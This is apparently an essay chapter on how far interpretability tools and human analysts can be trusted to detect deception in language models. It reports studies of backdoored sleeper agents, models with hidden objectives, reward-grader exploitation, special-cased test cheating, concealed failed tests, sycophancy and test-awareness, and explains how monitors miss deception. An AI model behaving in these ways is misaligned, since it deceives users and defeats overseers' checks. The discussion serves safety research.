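To check an interpretability tool without relying on its own readings, researchers need a model whose internal states they know because they put them there. The closest thing is probably Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023. It translates a short human-written program into the weights of a network, so anyone can check a tool's account of the network against the program. But these programs do simple things, such as sorting a list, and nobody can write one for a complex behavior such as deceiving a customer.

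To test tools for detecting properties like deception, researchers train a model to have a habit or a secret, then check whether the tools can find it. They call such models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a certain cue appeared in the prompt and then, for example, to write code with security holes. They made one probe without any examples of the bad behaviour, using the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. This probe predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that their training method might have made the signal unusually easy to find.

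Harder tests have had more modest results. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues had a language model investigate another model with a hidden objective, using several tools, including one for reading the other model's activations. It identified the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When another program combined the findings of many separate investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent.

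*AuditBench*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), extends this approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Some tools that did well when tested alone were little help to an automated investigator. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from example conversations, and further training not to confess made models harder to catch. So a detection rate measured on models trained one way may not hold for models trained another way, even if the hidden behaviour is the same.

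*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a more specific reason to doubt that success carries over to states that nobody intended. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. They could often tell from the difference in activations what the training had been about, even on the first few words of unrelated text. This held for models with 1 to 32 billion weights. When they mixed ordinary text into the training material, these traces largely disappeared.

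A tool could therefore do well on model organisms by detecting the marks of recent, narrow training. A model that gradually learned to deceive people during ordinary training might not have those marks, so a tool that passed the test could still miss the deception.

The grid comparison also fails for intentions, which matter most to the analyst. Researchers who teach a model a secret word can be fairly sure that the model has the word. Researchers who train a model to write insecure code know what it does, but they didn't write an intention into it as a draughtsman writes a letter in a square. They still have to infer whether it means to harm the user or has only learned to produce a certain kind of code after a certain cue.

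A monitor's makers can estimate its false-positive rate from ordinary honest sessions, without training a special model, but they need model organisms to estimate its detection rate. Doubts about whether results from model organisms carry over therefore apply to the detection rate. Suppose the running example's monitor catches 95 per cent of trained-in deception but only half of the deception that arises by itself. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the chance that an alarm is right falls from about 9 per cent to about 5. The effect on the absence of an alarm is larger, since the monitor now misses 50 deceptive transcripts in every 100,000 instead of five.

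### Two alarms

If one alarm from the running example's monitor leaves a 9 per cent chance of deception, the analyst could install another monitor that is just as good. Suppose that the two are *independent*, meaning that when a transcript is honest, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other any more likely, and that the same goes for missed deception. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of deception by 95:

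1/999 × 95 × 95 ≈ 9.03

Odds of about nine to one are a probability of about 90 per cent. Of 100,000 transcripts, both monitors would flag about 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and only about ten of the 99,900 honest ones. Each monitor's flag is mediocre evidence by itself, but the two together are fairly strong evidence, which illustrates Hacking's argument from coincidence.

Almost all of the gain depends on independence. The table below varies only how often the new monitor repeats the old one's false alarms. Each monitor still has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and their misses are still independent.

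| Share of the old monitor's false alarms that the new one repeats | Honest transcripts that both flag, per 100,000 | Chance of deception when both flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 15% |
| 100% | 999 | 8% |

Two probes trained on the same examples are likely to be well down this table. Suppose that none of the honest examples included fiction, so both probes learned to treat invented stories as deception. If 1 per cent of honest transcripts contain fiction, and the probes flag all of these but no other honest transcripts, each has a false-positive rate of exactly 1 per cent. But they make their mistakes on the same transcripts, so when both flag a transcript, the analyst learns no more than she would from one probe. The fault is in the training examples, so reading a different layer of the model or using a more complicated kind of probe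 won't fix it.

Roxanne is also at the bottom of the table. She compares the gauge with what she believes about the tank, but that belief comes from the gauge, so it repeats every error the gauge makes.

A company can measure how often two monitors make the same mistakes by running both on many transcripts it believes to be honest and counting how many of one monitor's false alarms the other repeats. If the first monitor has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the company would need about 10,000 transcripts to get 100 false alarms. This count misses mistakes that the monitors share with the people who labelled the transcripts. If those people also mistook role-play for deception, the monitors' shared errors would be counted as correct detections. For the coding session, the analyst would probably do better to open the test log than to use a second probe, because the log can show that the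 tests failed and its record doesn't depend on how people labelled role-play in the training examples.

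## Is a tool that describes internal states in sentences an instrument or a source of testimony?

Someone who sees 0.93 on an unmarked screen learns nothing about deception because she doesn't know what the number stands for, but she could understand a sentence without a label. Suppose a company replaces its monitor's numerical display with one that prints, "The model knows that two tests failed and expects the user not to check." If an engineer told a visitor this, most people would think he was justified in believing her, and many philosophers would add that he needed no evidence of her past accuracy. If the printed sentence is also testimony, it may give the visitor a kind of justification that a dial could not.

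Automated readers already print sentences of this kind. Each is a model trained to describe another model's activations.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the best-known kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the activations for a single token and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only those paragraphs and tries to work out what the activations were. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructed numbers are close to the real ones, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer still. The score is

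fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where h is the real list of activations, h′ is the reconstruction, and m is the average list over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody knows what a given activation means, so nobody can label a description of it right or wrong. But a computer can easily check how well another model can rebuild the activation from the description. Using this measure avoids the shortage of labelled examples that people building deception probes face.

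However, the score does not require the paragraphs to be readable. The researchers therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise passages of text by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these summaries, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from what it had learned. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even as their reconstruction scores improved.

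### Why a false sentence can go unpunished

The score applies to the whole description, so a false sentence can help if it suggests roughly the right activations. For example, one description produced from a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention, but the wrong name would still point the reconstructor towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from a description generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt more than deleting an irrelevant one. Both tendencies were too noisy to be used to identify the false claims in a particular description.

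In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. For each one, the original text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis. Yet a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Someone reading the description of the Hart passage would learn that it concerned a man's real name, but would get the name wrong.

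These figures may overstate the problem, because the judge compared claims with the text and could count a correct claim about the model's private processing as unsupported. But if an autoencoder invents names that anyone can check, there is little reason to expect its claims about hidden intentions to be more accurate.

A true claim can also fail to reduce the reconstruction error, as Lek and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must guess a vector of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If the description correctly adds that the activation is horizontal, only the first two possibilities remain. The errors are then 0 and 4, which still average 2. No other guess does better, so training does not reward the verbaliser for including this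 information.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how little a single false claim affects the reconstruction. Making one claim about the conversation false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, with the lists treated as directions in space. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The original descriptions beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat versions with one altered claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. That test used just 35 conversations, so the 60.2 per cent result is compatible with guessing.

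Denamganaï's assumption that the original descriptions were true weakens the test. If a claim was already false before it was altered, even a good reconstructor shouldn't be expected to do better with the original. This could have happened often, since Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 per cent of claims from the released autoencoder for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, were unsupported or contradicted. The comparison still shows that changes that would matter a great deal to an analyst make almost no difference to the reconstructor.

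It may be possible to train automated readers to invent less. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. The claims became substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. But a judge can reward only true claims that it can check, and nobody can yet check whether the model meant to mislead the user.

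### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture anything that affects behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited a description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and shifted the model's activations by the difference between the two outputs. When the shift was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The researchers considered the shift successful about half the time.

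This shows that the reconstructor had learned which activations lead to "mouse". It is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, since the same intervention might have worked even if the model had been planning a different rhyme.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and shifted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model wasn't repeating a word they had planted. The behaviour was fragile, though, and they apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

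They also had a language model investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known biases of automated graders, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator with an autoencoder identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the data that had instilled it. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

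The successful investigators may not have been learning about the activations. The altered model had learned about the biases from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so it contained the same information and sometimes named the study. It may have read this from the activations or drawn on what it already contained. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment, though not to an investigator who only wants to find the motive.

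The most important findings concern models that suspect a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, they flagged 16 per cent of responses, though Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. They flagged 26 per cent of responses to SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

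Nobody could check these results against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect its beliefs. When they made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each. When they pushed the model's activations towards those that occur when it is told about a test, the rate rose in all six tests they tried, and it fell when they pushed the other way.

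With the rewritten prompts, the verbaliser could also have produced the same pattern by recovering the text from the activations and judging for itself whether it looked like a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests. The pushes are harder to explain this way, because the prompts stayed the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the rate rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but warn that a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

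### Questions and answers

Another kind of automated reader answers questions about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this on about a million examples. The training rewards true answers, but only to questions that researchers can already answer, such as whether a film review is positive. The team then tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method for reading activations. They warn that oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

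A question can also suggest its own answer, which is partly why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions. If an autoencoder's description mentions Russian before anyone has asked about languages, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to the question of whether the model thinks the user is Russian.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that even their improved oracles often produce made-up answers, but that repeating a question helps identify answers that are more likely to be right. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of an oracle's single answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3 per cent were right, but this left answers for only about a fifth of the cases.

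They also found that some oracles nearly always answer "No". On a test for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right exactly half the time. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle would therefore have been a useful instrument for someone who read these scores, even though its stated answers were no better than guessing.

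It is less certain that either kind of tool adds to what people can learn from the visible text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who include developers of both methods, had a language model predict whether a small edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two variables were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The predicting model did no better with oracles or autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it did.

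The transcripts may already have contained everything the activations could have added, but descriptions of activations can contain information about a model that one couldn't get by asking it. Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the date of a piece of prose, the native language of a student essayist, and the age of a blogger. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better with an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than with the original text.

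### Can a tool give its word?

Ernest Sosa thinks instruments and speakers justify beliefs in the same basic way. A fuel gauge and a neighbour who says the bridge is closed can both give us knowledge, because each is a reliable source in the circumstances. On this view, an analyst's justification for believing an automated reader's sentences depends on how reliable those sentences are, whether the reader is an instrument or a speaker.

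Stephen Wright replied in 2014 that people can take attitudes towards speakers that they can't coherently take towards instruments. He concluded that speakers can provide a kind of justification that instruments can't, and that reliability therefore doesn't fully explain what justifies a belief based on testimony. Philosophers of trust often discuss resentment as an attitude of this sort. A driver can resent a neighbour who sent him to a closed bridge for fun, but he can only be annoyed at a stuck gauge that leaves him without petrol. Richard Moran gives a related account, on which someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and so offers you a reason that a mere sign of the truth doesn't.

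Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who overhears a conversation receives no such assurance, yet seems to have as good a reason to believe what is said as the intended listener. But even if Wright and Moran are right about people, their argument doesn't give the visitor a reason to believe the printed sentence about the failed tests. If the sentence is false, nobody has lied to him or broken a promise, and the makers haven't vouched for it. Anthropic's researchers advise people to read the descriptions for their general themes and to check any finding by other means. This advice is testimony about the tool, and it counts against believing a single sentence on its own.

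The usual conditions for testimony support the same conclusion. *Testimonial Knowledge* (Graham, 2016) lists three that philosophers commonly place on a belief based on testimony: someone's assertion must be among its causes, the hearer must take it to be an assertion, and the hearer must rely on the source, not on background knowledge, for the connection to the truth. The visitor might meet the last two conditions but not the first, because no one has asserted anything to him.

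The analyst doesn't meet the last condition. She is like Susan in Graham's example, who knows that one of her patients is cheerful only when the sun is shining. When he arrives cheerful and remarks on the sunshine, she believes him because of his mood. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description is more likely to be true when the same theme recurs over several tokens. An analyst who trusts a description for that reason is likewise relying on what she knows about the source.

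Graham thinks that a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks. If he is right, the fact that a verbaliser doesn't believe what it writes doesn't settle whether it is a source of testimony. He describes a creationist who conscientiously teaches evolution and tells her pupils that a fossil shows that ancient humans lived nearby. She doesn't believe it, but they come to know it, because she wouldn't have said it unless it were true. The verbaliser has nothing like her commitment to saying only what the evidence supports. Its training rewarded text that helped to rebuild activations, and the wrong name in a passage about Korean history could do that quite well.

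### Believing without a track record

Many philosophers agree with Thomas Reid, who wrote in the eighteenth century, that a hearer can be justified in believing a speaker without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Children believe what adults say long before they can check it, and adults believe strangers who give them directions. David Hume thought that our trust in testimony rests on experience of how often people's reports are true. Elizabeth Fricker, a more recent critic of Reid's view, holds that a hearer has to look for signs that a speaker is insincere or doesn't know what she is talking about.

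If Reid's followers are right, testimony can justify a belief much as Pryor thinks perception does. Burge defended a version of this view in 1993. He argued that people are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason against it. His reason is that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and rational sources normally tend towards the truth, but he doesn't require the hearer to reason this way.

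A defender of the visitor could apply Burge's principle to the panel, since the sentence is intelligible and the visitor has no reason to doubt it. He also accepts software-compiled railway timetables without asking whose claims they are. But a railway company is responsible for its timetable and receives complaints when trains don't arrive.

The garbled text from the early training runs suggests a better answer to the defender. The descriptions could be unreadable even when reconstruction was good, so the researchers had to keep them readable by separate means, which could work whether or not the descriptions were true. A verbaliser's clear sentences therefore mainly show that its makers wanted readable text, even if a stranger's clear sentences may be a sign of a mind that usually tracks the truth.

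Language models arguably inherit some reliability from the people whose writing they learned from, since those people mostly wrote what they believed. This may be a reason to believe a model's statement that Paris is the capital of France, but no human author described what was happening inside this model during this session. Training on human writing could make the verbaliser's descriptions plausible even when they are false.

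Even if the default did extend to automated readers, anyone who has read that most of the claims in the released autoencoders' descriptions lacked support in the text would have a defeater. Only people like the visitor, who have read nothing about the tool, would keep their justification, and it would be odd if knowing less put them in a better position than the analyst.

### When the system writes about itself

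Many language models write reasoning before they answer, and a company can also have another model monitor this text. The text is a better candidate for testimony than an autoencoder's description because the system under study writes it. If the model has beliefs and intentions, the text might express them, and we can ask, as we would about a person's account of her reasons, whether it is sincere and whether its author knows what those reasons were.

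The answer to either question could be no. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the formula clearly affected what the model did, but the model never mentioned it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues edited the prompts of models that reason in writing and also found cases where the written reasoning misrepresented what caused the behaviour.

However, a monitor doesn't have to rely on the text as testimony. In another of Graham's examples, a woman sings in a soprano voice that she has a soprano voice. James believes her because he can hear it, so his belief isn't based on her testimony. Written reasoning can work in the same way. If a model multiplies two numbers step by step and uses each step to reach the next, the text is part of the calculation as well as a report of it. If the coding model writes a plan to hide two failed tests and then hides them, the analyst has strong evidence of deception,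 even if she would never trust the model's account of its own motives. If she finds no such plan, she learns much less, because the model may not have needed to write one.

The written text is also sometimes the better source. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude's written text showed suspicion of a test more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this was because the 50 points they sampled at random usually missed the short passage that expressed the suspicion.

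### What a sentence adds to a number

When a panel prints sentences, the visitor doesn't need to know what a high score stands for, because he can read the claim directly. But he still needs some reason to think that the panel prints this sentence mainly when it is true, just as he needed a reason to think that high scores go with deception. Without such a reason, his belief is easier to form but no better justified. If he has one, his justification is still mediate because it depends on that reason.

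Sentences can also make that reason harder to get. A probe has one scale, so its makers can test how often scores above 0.9 are right. An automated reader can print sentences that nobody has seen before, and a single description may contain ten claims of different kinds. Its makers can compare claims about a text's subject, and the names it mentions, with the text itself to estimate how often each kind is right. For the sentence about the failed tests, the analyst can use the log to check whether two tests failed, but not what the model expected the user to do, because the log doesn't record that.

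## What does the human analyst contribute?

Keith Lehrer, who invented Mr Truetemp, thought that the same instrument can be a trustworthy source for one person and not for another. Someone who understands it may learn an important fact from a reading that means nothing to someone else. Even if both get correct information from the reading and believe it, Lehrer held that only the one who understands the instrument *knows* that the information is correct. He suggested that the difference lies in how trustworthy the people are, since the instrument is the same.

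The analyst seems to need to know what a reading indicates and when it stops indicating that. She may not need to know how the instrument works, since a driver can learn from a fuel gauge without having heard of floats. Nor is that knowledge enough, because an engineer could explain every weight in a deception probe without knowing whether anyone had tested it on reports about software. With a new kind of instrument, much of what the analyst needs to know consists of judgements that may be wrong.

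### Judgements before and during a reading

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had to make many judgements before they could test tools on their models with hidden behaviours. One tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very long list. Each feature gets a name based on the text that activates it.

The researchers who built this tool read activations at layer 50 while the model processed 50 generic prompts, and took the 50 most active features at each token. They then had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme, because they considered these probably noise. They developed the tools on 12 models whose hidden behaviours they knew. An investigator who later sees a feature about AI regulation relies on all these choices, perhaps without knowing about them.

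| Judgement | When someone usually makes it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool and layer to use | Beforehand | The information is at another layer |
| Which examples to use | Beforehand | They include no fiction, so invented lies look like real ones |
| What to call a feature or score | Beforehand | The name fits only those examples |
| What to discard as noise | Beforehand | The filter removes something real |
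| Whether this case is like the tested ones | At each reading | Nobody tested reports about software |
| What else could explain the reading | At each reading | The analyst doesn't think of role-play |
| What to check next, and when to stop | At each reading | She stops at the first explanation that fits |

The makers of a fuel gauge have already done nearly all of this work, so the driver only has to notice when a steep slope or a faulty wire might throw off the reading. The analyst with a reading of 0.93 has much more left to do. Someone exploring a model with a sparse autoencoder may even have to name the features as she goes.

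### Names that fit one set of examples

Past attempts to name features have been discouraging. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single *neurons* in an early language model. Each neuron supplies one number in the list of activations. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences in a collection that gave it the highest values and looked for something these sentences had in common.

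In a collection of questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what various songs meant. In passages from Wikipedia, they described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. It would have been natural to call it a song-title neuron based on the Quora questions alone.

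Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-scoring sets for neurons but in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. However, they also found patterns in 82 per cent of the top-scoring sets for random directions, which amount to untrained probes. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happened partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The top-scoring sentences for almost any direction will therefore tend to resemble one another, and which sentences they are depends on the collection they are drawn from.

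For neurons, the annotators disagreed in only 8 per cent of the sets about whether there was a pattern. But two analysts can agree on what they see and still be wrong about what it shows about the model.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests a further cause: the annotators saw only the highest-scoring sentences. Those sentences can show that most inputs that strongly activate a neuron fit its label, but not that inputs that fit the label usually activate the neuron. To test the song-title label, someone would also have to search novels and encyclopedias for sentences about songs and see how neuron 221 responded to them.

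An explanation can also look convincing when it has little to do with what a model learned. Some methods explain a model's decision by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that one popular group of these methods was insensitive to whether the model had been trained. If a highlighted dog's face looks like a good explanation even when the model has learned nothing about dogs, the viewer is probably convinced because they recognize the dog.

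### What practice does for radiologists

Perhaps analysts would do better with years of practice. Radiologists have had that practice, and researchers have measured their performance on a very large scale.

In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women and 192 readers, using only cases where the two readers had judged independently. At first screenings, the readers agreed on 93.6 per cent of the women. But because most women don't need to be recalled, two people who recalled women at random, at the same rates as these readers, would have agreed on 83 per cent. Of the 10,721 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both wanted to recall only 48 per cent.

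The readers disagreed mainly about healthy women. Among those whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers chose 84 per cent of the women who had a cancer diagnosis by their next screening, but only 45 per cent of the others. A second opinion was therefore quite informative:

| Readers who wanted to recall the woman | Women | Share diagnosed with cancer by the next screening |
|---|---|---|
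| Both | 5,179 | 13% |
| One | 5,542 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 75,566 | 0.6% |

Individual readers can differ widely in accuracy. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008) compared 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms. They caught 84 per cent of the cancers on average, but individual detection rates ranged from 63 to 97 per cent and false-positive rates from 15 to 66 per cent. The seven who didn't routinely read mammograms caught about as many cancers as the rest, but wrongly flagged 44 per cent of healthy women, compared with 34 per cent for the routine readers. If practice explains the difference, it helped the routine readers avoid false positives more than it helped them detect cancers.

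Practice seems to produce something like recognition. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 readers 160 mammograms for half a second each and asked how likely each was to be abnormal. The readers distinguished cancers from normal images with an average AUROC of about 0.73. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people without training did no better than chance, whether they had half a second or as long as they liked.

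But these first impressions were unreliable. Readers often changed their ratings when they saw the same images again at least a month later. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the median reader's agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.52, and agreement between readers was only 0.31. A suspicious first impression was still useful. Of the 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious, an average of 11 showed cancer, two were normal, and the rest came from women who developed cancer later. Of the 20 rated least suspicious, five showed cancer and four were normal, so readers still had reason to keep looking when an image did not seem suspicious at first.

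These results don't suggest that radiologists can rely on a glance alone. Gandomkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which the readers who did best at a glance were not necessarily the best under normal conditions, and radiologists sometimes dismissed a first impression after inspecting the image carefully. An analyst who has learned to recognise deception at a glance, as a physicist learns to report particles from their trails, would have similar reasons to still read the transcript.

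### Practice with answers

Radiologists also find out whether they were right. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious patch was cancer, and a later screening can reveal a cancer that both readers missed. Many radiologists discuss cases with other specialists at meetings, or compare their readings with laboratory results.

It is hard to tell how much of their skill comes from this feedback. In the half-second experiment, readers who had performed more biopsies in the past year or who read more screening mammograms each week were slightly better at detecting cancer. Years of experience made no clear difference. How often readers compared their readings with laboratory results, the most direct measure of feedback, made no clear difference either. With only 39 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

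Still, researchers can use these records of later cancers to work out that one radiologist caught 97 per cent of cancers and another caught 63 per cent. An analyst of a language model has no comparable test to confirm whether the model was being deceptive. If she practises on models trained to keep a secret, she may learn to recognise only the marks of that training, and she can seldom tell from a log what a model intended. She could become much faster and more confident over ten years, and no one would be able to tell whether she had become more accurate.

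### Searching a model for a secret

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that this was its objective. All four teams could exchange messages with the model. The three that could also examine its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth did not. This is good evidence that people with enough access can sometimes find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much their skill contributed. A team also can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

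Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator instead of a human analyst, so they could test each tool in 16 runs on each model. Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful additional tool had another model write varied text openings for the model under study to continue, which raised the rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but not others.

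One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs without extra tools, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder displayed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to question the model about AI policy until its answers, rather than the features, provided clear evidence of the bias.

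Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the known tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was an excellent clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In a third case, conversation summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic. This was its hidden behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. In both cases, the investigator had the evidence it needed but failed to think of the right explanation.

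The investigator could also trust a tool too much. One tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty and showed the resulting answers beside the normal ones. The altered answers often included confessions to faults the model didn't have. The investigator followed up on these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below its rate with no extra tool.

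People might have drawn better conclusions from the same outputs, or been misled by different ones. An instrument's accuracy in a trial doesn't determine how much someone will learn from it. The user still has to think of an explanation that the reading doesn't supply, and know when to stop trusting the instrument.

### Treating oneself as a thermometer

If an analyst's error rate can be measured, perhaps she should treat her own judgement as one more instrument. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) says that treating someone as a thermometer means using their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. He asks whether he should treat himself the same way. If so, it seems he can't reasonably trust his own convictions over another person's unless he already has reason to think he is more likely to be right. White argues that some facts about probability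 may make this less troubling than it sounds.

Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, an instrument that is equally likely to be right whether the true answer is yes or no. Bayes' rule works as it did for the monitor, except that one accuracy figure determines both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

In the running example, one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, and a transcript that sets off the alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being deceptive. Suppose the analyst rereads the flagged transcript and judges that the model was deceiving the user. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the monitor's, the probability rises to about 28 per cent. If she is right only half the time, the probability stays at about 9 per cent, however sure she feels. If an equally reliable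 colleague independently judges that the model was honest, the probability returns to about 9 per cent.

The analyst can use this arithmetic to judge whether a model was deceiving someone. Schoenfield argues that it fails when people use it to judge what their evidence supports. In her example, a cargo pilot must decide whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts out 50 per cent confident that she does. She knows that the dials and gauges strongly support one answer or the other, and after some reasoning, she concludes that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has probably been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that reduces pilots' reasoning about such evidence to guesswork without their noticing. Many philosophers think her confidence should return to 50 per cent.

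It is surprisingly hard to explain why the pilot should heed the warning. Before the flight, she would have said that the probability of having enough fuel, given a set of dial readings, did not depend on the state of her brain. If she still believes this, she should ignore the warning.

It might help to treat the pilot's conclusion as a reading from an instrument that measures what the dials support. Someone who learns that an instrument is no better than chance should return to her earlier opinion. So if the pilot should end up at 50 per cent, she must have started out only 50 per cent confident that the dials supported having enough fuel. But someone that unsure what the dials support should also be only 50 per cent confident about the fuel when she sees them. The dials alone would then support neither answer, but in the story they do support one. If she realised this, she could no longer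 sensibly conclude that they supported having enough fuel, so there would be no conclusion to treat as a reading.

Schoenfield sketches a solution, but doesn't claim to have worked it out fully. A person has opinions she would give immediately and others she would reach only after reflection. In forming her immediate opinion, the pilot treats her reflective opinion as that of an expert, whom she consults by reasoning. According to the warning, this expert is unreliable today. Her doubt is then an ordinary one about whether an instrument, her own reflection, is reliable, and not a doubt about what it is rational to believe.

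The analyst doesn't think that every inference has to be a reading. If it were, she would need to consult another instrument to find out what her first reading supported, and so on. She can treat her verdicts on transcripts as readings and rely on her ability to multiply without treating that as a reading too.

### Is knowing one's error rate a defeater?

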